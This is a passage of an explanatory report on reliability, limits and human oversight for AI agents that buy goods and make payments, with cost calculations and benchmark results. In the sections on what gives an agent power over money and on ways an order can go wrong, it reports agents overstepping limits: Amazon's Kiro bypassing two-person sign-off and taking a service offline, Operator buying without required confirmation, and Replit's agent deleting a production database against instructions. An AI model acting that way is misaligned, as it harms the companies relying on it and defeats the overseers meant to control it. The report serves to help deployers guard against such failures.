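# Deploying autonomous agents in business processes and online payments: limits, reliability and monitoring

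## What a business agent is and how it acts

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and sometimes order and pay for goods. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, dates the rapid improvement of agents to late 2024. A company that lets an agent buy things without a person checking each purchase must decide how often the agent may fail, how much it may spend, how to detect mistakes and who will pay for them.

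Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Reid and colleagues also require the loop, and call a system without one a workflow or a prompt. The stricter definition suits business use better, because most of what is new about agents, good and bad, comes from the loop.

### The loop

The model sits inside ordinary software that Reid and colleagues call the harness. The harness turns the model's text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text. One attempt at a task goes like this:

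1. **Instruction.** A person or another program supplies the task. The harness adds standing rules and a list of the tools on offer.
2. **Model call.** The harness sends all of this to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, meaning one action through an outside program, such as a search, a database change or a payment.
3. **Tool call.** The harness carries out the request. If the company has set an approval checkpoint, the harness first waits for a person to agree.
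4. **Result.** The tool returns data or an error message, and the harness adds it to the history.
5. **Next call.** The harness sends the longer history back to the model, which picks the next action in the light of what happened.
6. **Stop.** The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request, when a person interrupts, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

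A run is one attempt by an agent, from receiving an instruction to stopping. A trace is the stored record of a run, including its inputs, tool calls, results and costs.

The cost of a run grows faster than its number of steps, because the harness normally sends the accumulated history with every model call and model providers bill by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. If a run makes 12 tool calls one at a time, the thirteenth model call includes the results of all 12. The harness usually treats the model's final message as the signal to stop, but the bare loop doesn't check that message against the facts, so a run can end with "order placed" when no order exists.

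### What gives an agent power over money

On its own, a language model only produces text. It can move money or change records only through what a company connects to it: credentials (passwords and access keys), stored payment details, and write access (permission to change records). *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive tool, gives a browser tool the login, or gives a code-running tool an access token.

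Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 public agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on the outside world. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though downloads probably reflect what developers try out more than what businesses run every day. Most tools that act do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing, high-stakes area.

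How much a tool can do matters as much as its type. A narrow tool might only create purchase orders, while a browser tool can press any button on any page it can open, including buttons nobody considered when setting up the agent.

What an agent can do also depends more on its permissions than on its instructions. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned a small bug fix, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 695 incidents drawn from two public databases.

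### Scripts, assistants and agents

A purchasing script without any AI can reorder gloves when fewer than 20 boxes remain, following steps that a programmer wrote and tested beforehand. If the supplier moves the order button, the script will probably fail. Because an agent isn't limited to fixed steps, it can look for the button elsewhere, but it can also press the wrong one.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) argues that this flexibility sacrifices too much reliability. An agent improvises in seconds a procedure that developers would normally spend weeks designing, testing and releasing in stages. If asked to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by e-mail, it may pick a message from a different Bob or confuse the dates in a long thread. The paper's alternative, still a proposal, is a shared library of tested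 workflows from which agents choose. A tested workflow covers only the requests its builders anticipated. In a common compromise, programmers fix the order of the steps and the model carries out each one.

An agent differs from an assistant in who performs the final act. An assistant drafts the purchase order, and a person reads it and sends it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) places such arrangements on a scale that starts with AI as a tool under full human control and moves through consultant and collaborator to expert, where the AI drives the work and the person gives guidance. The same model can fill any of these roles, depending on how a company sets it up.

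Wang and colleagues compared incidents in which a person took part in each contribution with incidents in which the agent led, and found all 12 of their types of failure in both groups. The groups differed in how far the harm spread and whether anyone could stop or reverse it. Keeping a person involved therefore does not by itself rule out these failures, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors.

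Businesses already tend to delegate work to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use on its chat website.

### One order, twelve actions

In this invented example, a company's purchasing agent places 2,000 orders a month. Orders average $150 and 12 actions each, for a monthly total of $300,000 and 24,000 actions. The agent uses narrow tools in the company's finance system and a browser on suppliers' public websites. A workshop manager asks for six boxes of nitrile gloves at $25 a box.

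| | Action | Where | Can a later action undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the manager's request | Finance system | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Check the department's remaining budget | Finance system | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | Search an approved supplier's catalogue | Supplier's website | Nothing to undo |
| 4 | Read the price, material and delivery date | Supplier's website | Nothing to undo |
| 5 | Create a purchase order for $150 | Finance system | Yes, by cancelling it |
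| 6 | Log in to the company's account | Supplier's website | Yes, by logging out |
| 7 | Put six boxes in the basket | Supplier's website | Yes, by emptying the basket |
| 8 | Enter the delivery address | Supplier's website | Yes, until the order goes in |
| 9 | Submit the order and pay with the stored card | Supplier's website | Not fully; a cancellation or refund depends on the supplier |
| 10 | Read the confirmation and order number | Supplier's website | Nothing to undo |
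| 11 | Record the order number and payment | Finance system | Yes, by correcting the entry |
| 12 | E-mail the manager the delivery date | Company e-mail | No; a second e-mail can only correct the first |

Two of the 12 actions, about 17%, are irreversible, meaning nothing done later can fully undo them. When Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of the classified calls were for software engineering, which differs from purchasing, so the low average is weak evidence about how often purchasing actions are irreversible.

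The order of the actions also matters. A misreading at action 4 does no harm until action 9, when the agent makes a purchase based on it. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) examines a real company's purchase-to-pay log, the record of its orders from request to payment. The log covered the situations that arise in purchasing quite well, but it did not always show which step should come next. The paper concludes that a company should assess the whole path of a case rather than each step in isolation.

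### Four ways the order can go wrong

If the top search result is latex gloves at the same price and the agent buys those, that is a *wrong result*. Every action was within the agent's permissions, the amount fits the budget, and the run ends with a success message. Quite possibly nobody notices until the manager opens the parcel.

If the approved supplier has run out and the agent pays a marketplace seller that the company never approved, it has taken an *unauthorised action*, even if the gloves are exactly right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real purchase of this kind, which OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. The paper also cites a case from July 2025 in which the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. According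 to Wang and colleagues, the founder whose company owned the data learned of the deletion only afterwards.

*Runaway spending* can start with an address form that keeps returning an error. The agent tries again, each attempt adds to the history, and the bill for model use climbs even though no gloves arrive. If the fault is at action 9 instead, each retry may buy another six boxes. Even runs without faults can differ in cost for the same task, which is why Rabanser and colleagues include steady use of resources in their measure of reliability. In *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, written for the trade publication VentureBeat, Plumb (2026) reported that 21% of surveyed enterprises could not halt such spending in real time.

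The last kind is *work left half done*. The payment goes through at action 9 and the connection drops before action 10. The supplier now has $150 and an order, but the finance system shows an open purchase order and no payment. Restarting the agent isn't enough to recover, because it would find no sign of the purchase when given the same request and might well make it again.

These kinds overlap, and a single success rate doesn't show the differences between them. If 99% of 2,000 monthly orders succeed, 20 still fail. Those failures could be e-mails with the wrong delivery date, which are a nuisance, or payments missing from the books, which are an accounting problem.

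### What companies actually run

Most agents in use have been more restricted than the one in the example, which takes 12 actions and pays without stopping. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 development teams and an online survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the analysis kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question on autonomy, 68% said their agents take at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

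The interviews help explain the short runs. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had set the order of tasks in advance. One agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. Another, which helps engineers with outages, can write bug reports but cannot change the live system. Some of these agents would only just pass Reid and colleagues' test for an agent. Of the surveyed systems, 92.5% served people rather than other software. A little over half of all users were the company's own employees, and mistakes do less harm when employees spot them than when customers do.

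Pan and colleagues recruited participants through events at Berkeley, online communities and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The results are also dated, because ten of the interviewed teams named models such as Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which much stronger models have since replaced.

Anthropic's figures, from late 2025 and early 2026, are newer and count tool calls instead of companies. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were real or simulated. Agents that make many calls weigh more heavily in the sample. In Anthropic's coding product, the very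 longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, so limits on autonomy were loosening at least there.

Products that run unattended are also on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of 30 agents, lists six business products whose agents can start when an e-mail arrives or a database changes and finish with no person involved. Four browser agents in the index ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. With that design, the purchasing agent would pause for approval only at actions 6 and 9.

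Estimates of how many companies go that far depend heavily on who is surveyed. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on 628 organisations, including regulators and AI vendors. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% further along. Firms that adopt agents do not necessarily let them act alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers only organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of its respondents allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Practice rarely changes that much in a month, so a different mix of respondents may account for part of the fall.

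Firms that trade in physical goods, the closest match to the example, look the most cautious. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 60 technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Only 5% of retailers let an agent execute anything, always with human approval, and in a sample this small that may be a single company. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses, found sourcing among the business functions least likely to use AI. This is consistent with the PYMNTS results, although the Census survey covers AI of every kind.

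## Deciding how reliable the agent must be and what a person must approve

Before a company lets its agent buy without a person checking each order first, it needs to know how many failures it can accept. Suppose a failed order costs the example company an average of $60 in return postage, staff time and rushed replacements. If the company will accept losses of $1,500 a month, it can accept 25 failures in 2,000 monthly orders, so the agent must get at least 98.75% of orders right.

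### From orders to actions

Each order takes 12 actions, and a single bad one can spoil it. If every action must succeed, each succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then an order of n actions has this chance of success:

success = p^n

To get 98.75% of orders right over 12 actions, the agent must get each action right about 99.9% of the time. A slightly lower rate of 99.5% per action reduces the share of correct orders to 94.2% (0.995^12). About 117 of the agent's 2,000 monthly orders then fail, costing about $7,000, compared with about 24 failures costing about $1,400 at 99.9%.

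### When the formula misleads

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 19 models, using chains of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated business software. Multiplying the models' success rates on the separate tasks gave a predicted completion rate of 41% for the 20-task chains, but the models completed 74%, excluding two groups with many chains that no model could finish.

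Part of that gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate step of a long chain. Errors also cluster, so a model that handles the early tasks in one simulated environment tends to handle the later ones too.

The decision about review can change if errors cluster in certain orders. Suppose 1 order in 20 is difficult, and the agent gets each action in those orders wrong 10% of the time but makes no errors on the rest. It still gets 99.5% of actions right on average, but only about 72 orders fail each month, compared with 117 if errors were evenly spread. If the company can recognise the 100 difficult orders, it can get nearly all the benefit of checking by reviewing only those.

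Agents also repair some of their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. At that rate, the 117 failed orders would fall to about 81. But recovery depended heavily on feedback from the surroundings, and shopping often gives little. For example, a supplier's website will reject an invalid postcode but accept an order for the wrong gloves. An agent that notices the mistake after paying may also be too late to fix it.

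Agents often fail to act even on useful feedback. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, annotated by an AI model. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Rahman and colleagues also found that one wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. This can make each failure bigger, but it does not add to the number of failed orders in the formula, which already counts an order as failed after one error. Errors can also cluster across orders. If a supplier redesigns its website, every order placed there that day may fail. The formula is good enough for a first estimate, but a company that has records of complete orders should use the failure rate in those records.

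### When checking every order pays

Suppose a reviewer paid $36 an hour spends five minutes checking each order. Each check costs $3, so checking all 2,000 orders costs $6,000 a month. If the reviewer catches every error in time, each failure caught saves $60, so checking every order saves money only if more than 5% of orders fail. When the agent is 99.5% reliable per action, 5.8% of orders fail, and the checks save slightly more than they cost. At 99.9%, the failure rate is far below 5%, and the checks cost more than they save.

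Reviewers miss some failures. If q is the share of orders that fail and d is the share of failures the reviewer catches, review saves money when q × d × $60 is more than $3. For the 99.5% agent, the reviewer must catch at least 86% of failures. One reference point comes from industrial plants, where HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable.

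| Success per action | Failed orders a month | Monthly loss without review | Net gain if reviewer catches all | Net gain at 90% | Net gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 227 | $13,600 | +$7,600 | +$6,300 | +$800 |
| 99.5% | 117 | $7,000 | +$1,000 | +$300 | −$2,500 |
| 99.9% | 24 | $1,400 | −$4,600 | −$4,700 | −$5,300 |

The table leaves out the cost of good orders that a reviewer wrongly stops, so it flatters review somewhat.

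### How carefully people check

The available experiments suggest that a 90% catch rate is optimistic for people who approve an agent's actions one after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one routine permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the purchasing agent is 99.5% reliable per action, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of its failures would save about $950 a month for the $6,000 spent on review.

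A purchasing clerk may do better than the testers, who had no project of their own at risk. The test may also understate how well people do, because Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests, but this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. The users' rejection of 39% of the agent's plans is stronger evidence. People seem to look harder at a whole proposal than at one of many small steps, which is a reason to ask a buyer to approve the finished basket once instead of approving every click.

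Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment closer to shopping. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the task required. Those who decided on every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones, including a $25 airport lounge pass that about a third approved. They spent around eight seconds on each decision, compared with five minutes in the example, and also blocked about 6% of the actions the task needed.

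Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, marking each one "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still came back to them. A company that writes "ask a person" into every rule is likewise mostly postponing the decision. The group also blocked fewer unrequested actions than the people who had no rules, but this comparison is weaker because Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment.

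Approval can also turn into habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A system that treats past approvals as evidence of trust, and widens the agent's permissions accordingly, may be counting approvals that people gave out of fatigue.

Experienced users approve fewer steps individually but still monitor the agent. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of its coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That approach works for code, which a programmer can test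 and usually restore, but less well for a card payment that goes through in a second.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that referring only some actions to a person is safer than referring all of them. The example company's 2,000 orders come to about 95 each working day. With the 99.9% agent, roughly one of those 95 is wrong, and a reviewer who has just approved 60 others is likely to have trouble spotting it.

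### Errors too costly to average

So far every failure has cost $60. Now suppose that, once in 20,000 orders, the agent buys 800 boxes of gloves instead of 8, at $25 a box, and the supplier refuses to take them back. The company loses about $20,000, which averages out to $1 an order. Even with this dollar included, checking every order from the 99.9% agent would save at most $1.72 an order, less than the $3 each check costs.

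The average is correct but a poor guide to what the company should do. With 24,000 orders a year, the company has about a 70% chance of at least one such error, and a single error costs as much as 14 months of ordinary failures. A small firm might not have the cash to cover it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a good average score.

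Aviation and process control set stricter reliability targets for worse failures. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance to aircraft makers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity. For catastrophic failures, Rabanser and colleagues give the target as one per billion flight hours. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

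In process control, engineers first estimate how often a hazard would arise without protection, then decide how often they can tolerate it. The protective systems must reduce the risk by the ratio of the first rate to the second. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists four grades of protection. A system at the lowest grade fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when needed, and one at the highest between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. By HSE's figures, a typical human operator only just reaches the lowest grade.

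The same method works for the gloves. Without protection, the company should expect the $20,000 error 1.2 times a year. If it will tolerate one such error every ten years, it must make the error twelve times rarer. A reviewer who misses 1 in 10 would make it only ten times rarer. Adding a simple program that compares each quantity with past orders, and also misses 1 in 10, would make it a hundred times rarer, provided the program's misses are independent of the reviewer's.

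It is easy to add a safeguard that is not independent of the agent it checks. HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system and of each other, for example by using different technology or a different manufacturer. A second copy of the same AI model does not meet this standard. In one test in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Using models from different companies reduced this correlation but did not eliminate it. A simple quantity limit in ordinary software is cruder than an AI reviewer, but it has less in common with the agent it checks.

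### Which orders should go to a person

If people can check only some orders well, the company has to choose which ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In purchasing, this usually means considering the amount, whether the company can get its money back, and the agent's confidence level.

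**Amount.** The company can use the break-even calculation to set the threshold. Suppose a failure costs 40% of an order's value, as $60 does of $150, and a reviewer catches 90% of failures. With the 99.9% agent, a $3 check saves more than it costs only on orders above about $700. If 40 orders a month are that large, the checks cost $120 instead of $6,000, and the mistaken order for 800 boxes would be among those checked. An agent that keeps retrying a payment can place ten orders of $150 without reaching a per-order limit, so the threshold should also cover the day's total with each supplier. The company can include the same limits in any signed authority it gives the agent to pay.

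Every order in the example contains an irreversible payment, so a rule requiring approval for all irreversible actions would send all 2,000 orders to a person. A more useful rule would require approval for payments the company is unlikely to recover, such as those for custom-made goods or transfers to a new bank account, whatever the amount. The agent should pause for approval immediately before action 9, when the basket, price and address are final. Approval at action 5, when the agent creates the purchase order, would not catch a wrong quantity entered in the basket at action 7.

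The agent can estimate its own chance of success and ask for help when that is low. If a check costs $3 and the reviewer catches 90% of failures, the agent should ask whenever its estimate is below about 94%. This directs reviewers' attention to where it is most useful, but only if the estimates predict failure, which the company must test first. Anthropic's coding agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though not necessarily at the right moments. Rahman and colleagues found that in 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never detected the first one. An agent that has misread "latex" as "nitrile" may still give a high estimate. A low estimate is a good reason to add a check, but the company should keep any check that the amount requires, even when the estimate is high.

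The agent must not be able to waive these rules. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted account. Separate software then uses permissions and checks to enforce the instructions about when the agent must seek confirmation.

The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. A purchasing request that reads only "Submit form?" hides the effect of approval in the same way. A better request shows the item, quantity, total, supplier and return terms next to the manager's original words, so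 the reviewer can see if the agent has chosen latex gloves when the manager asked for nitrile.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. Here that would exclude the workshop manager, who wants the gloves but is also the person most likely to notice that they are the wrong kind. The company could have the manager confirm the item and someone in finance approve the payment. The paper also suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, a sign that reviewers are approving out of habit. A more direct test is to plant a few wrong orders, with payment blocked, among the real ones and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 6 in 10 rather than 9 in 10, the $700 threshold rises to about $1,050, and the company needs another safeguard against the $20,000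 mistake.

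## Testing reliability before deployment

The example company needs an agent that gets at least 98.75% of its orders right. The company can measure an agent's success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with automatic marking. But an average success rate doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones.

Say Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Both average 90%. To separate them, a tester can run each task several times and calculate pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. For five runs:

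Agent A: 0.9^5 = 0.59

Agent B: (1 + 0.8^5) / 2 = 0.66

The gap is modest, but Agent B is much more useful. If the company can recognise the tasks that B always gets right, it can leave those to the agent and have people review the others. It can't divide the work this way with Agent A, because every task is equally likely to fail.

According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. Testers normally estimate it from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. They divide the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to pick k from all n, then average over tasks. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 8 runs of a task, its estimated pass^5 for that task is 21/56, or 0.375.

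The more common pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on an agent's performance over repeated runs and pass^k as a lower bound. Pass@k can be the right measure for writing code, because a programmer can keep the attempt that works, but a company can't place an order five times and keep the best one.

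The two measures can differ widely even for strong models. In *E-Bench* (2026), a July test of multi-step work in software products, Kimi-K3 had the highest average, 73.8%. It solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 58.8% in all three (pass^3), so about 29% of tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If the failures had been spread evenly over all tasks, pass^3 would have been just 40%, so Kimi-K3 resembles Agent B more than Agent A.

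### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and use twelve measures to assess them. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

*Consistency* means that repeated runs of a task turn out alike. For outcomes, the measure is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Agent A would score 0.64 and Agent B 0.68. With only five runs a task, the measure reads high. An agent that really succeeds half the time on every task should score 0 but will average about 0.2. Other measures compare the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the use of time and money between runs.

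*Robustness* is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness separately for faults in tools, changes in data formats and rewordings of the instructions. If a purchasing agent gets 99% of orders right when a manager writes "six boxes of nitrile gloves" but 90% when the manager writes "6 bx nitrile gloves pls", its robustness to wording is 90% divided by 99%, or 0.91.

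*Predictability* depends on the agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the runs where it states 80% confidence. The measure groups runs by stated confidence and subtracts the average gap between confidence and success from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every order and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't help anyone find the bad orders. The Brier score combines both properties:

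Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Safety* combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violations could do:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. This formula can make a worrying agent look safe. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, and still scored 0.96. For a company that makes purchases, the 6.4% violation rate is more useful than the score.

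The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

### How fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. They also tested five reworded versions of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate runs, the test software injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, or changed date formats and field names. After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

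Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily and reliability only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nothing on GAIA, where the agent has to cope with the open internet. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, has detailed τ-bench results for individual models, including Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026:

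| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Haiku's consistency score looks respectable only because the model failed so regularly, so consistency should be read alongside accuracy. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points but consistency changed by only 0.03. That difference means very little, because with 26 tasks, a single task that improves from four successes in five attempts to five adds 0.025 to the consistency score.

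Calibration improved most clearly across the newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence runs did no better than setting aside runs at random, which weakens the case for letting the purchasing agent decide when to ask for help. The agents also gave their confidence estimates after finishing the task, which for a purchase is after the payment.

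Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models. A test of a purchasing agent should therefore check every amount exactly, even if the order otherwise looks right.

Most models did well when tools failed, but the test was milder than a fault rate of 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls. The software also injects a fault in place of the call, so the tool never acts. The test therefore leaves out the most expensive fault in purchasing, in which the payment goes through but the confirmation is lost.

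Rabanser and colleagues list other limits of their study. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and their choice of measures is partly subjective. The AI judge may make mistakes. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may overstate the reliability of agents with more typical settings.

A more basic objection is that a capable enough agent doesn't need separate reliability measures, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but argue that current models are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. For outcome consistency, the objection holds to some extent even for agents well short of perfect, because one that gets 98.75% of orders right can't score below 0.95, however its failures are distributed. But accuracy in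 a tidy test is weak evidence of accuracy when requests are reworded or tools fail, and it doesn't show whether a failure costs $60 or $20,000.

In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May. Less data is available for newer models. An unofficial *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, covering a successor to τ-bench, lists Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at about 79%, but it reports only accuracy and cost, not the other measures. Faulty tasks that no model can pass are one possible reason that models from different companies have such similar scores.

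### What the business benchmarks measure

τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the marking, a run succeeds if the final database matches the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information. The paper argues that AI-simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people. This matters less for a purchasing agent, which mostly works from a written request, unless it often asks the manager questions.

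Later versions are harder. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a bank with 698 policy documents, which the agent must search both for the rules and for some of the tools it needs. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published results as of July were around 25% for a single attempt. Even when given the right documents, the best models reached only about 40%, so finding the applicable rule is only part of the difficulty. A purchasing policy scattered over old e-mails and a company intranet could cause similar problems.

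Scores on other office work are also well below the company's target. On Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), in which agents diagnose faults in running computer systems, leading models scored below 50% in May. These tasks are much harder than reordering gloves, and stronger models have come out since, so the scores don't predict how a purchasing agent will do. They are also a poor measure of reliability, because many testers still report averages. *AgentMercury* (2026), for example, ran each task in a newer version of τ-bench four times and reported the average success rate.

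*Anchor* (2026) introduces ERP-Bench, the closest match to the example. Its 300 tasks cover order fulfilment, stock management and manufacturing, and run in Odoo, business software that real companies use. Agents work with purchase orders, suppliers' price lists and invoices through either a programming interface or the normal website. Each task starts with a fresh copy of the database, so a mistake in one run can't affect the next.

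*ERPBench* (2026) shows why a company shouldn't choose a model only because it ranks first on a benchmark. It tested six model families on 100 matched business problems, with and without competitors in the same market. DeepSeek's model did best alone, and Google's Gemini did best against competitors. A different purchasing policy or set of suppliers might also change the ranking.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses two that illustrate this. ThinkingBox-Bench compares the final records with a correct version, so an agent fails if it makes the right decision but enters it in an unusual form. APEX-Agents covers banking, law and consulting, where the agent produces a memo or an analysis and a grader judges it against a list of criteria. Comparing records suits purchasing, but checking the total is not enough. *Bank-World*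 (2026), a banking benchmark, includes failures in which the overall balance is correct but the agent has ignored an approval rule or what a recipient was entitled to. The equivalent in the example is an agent charging a $150 order to the wrong department.

### When the grading is wrong

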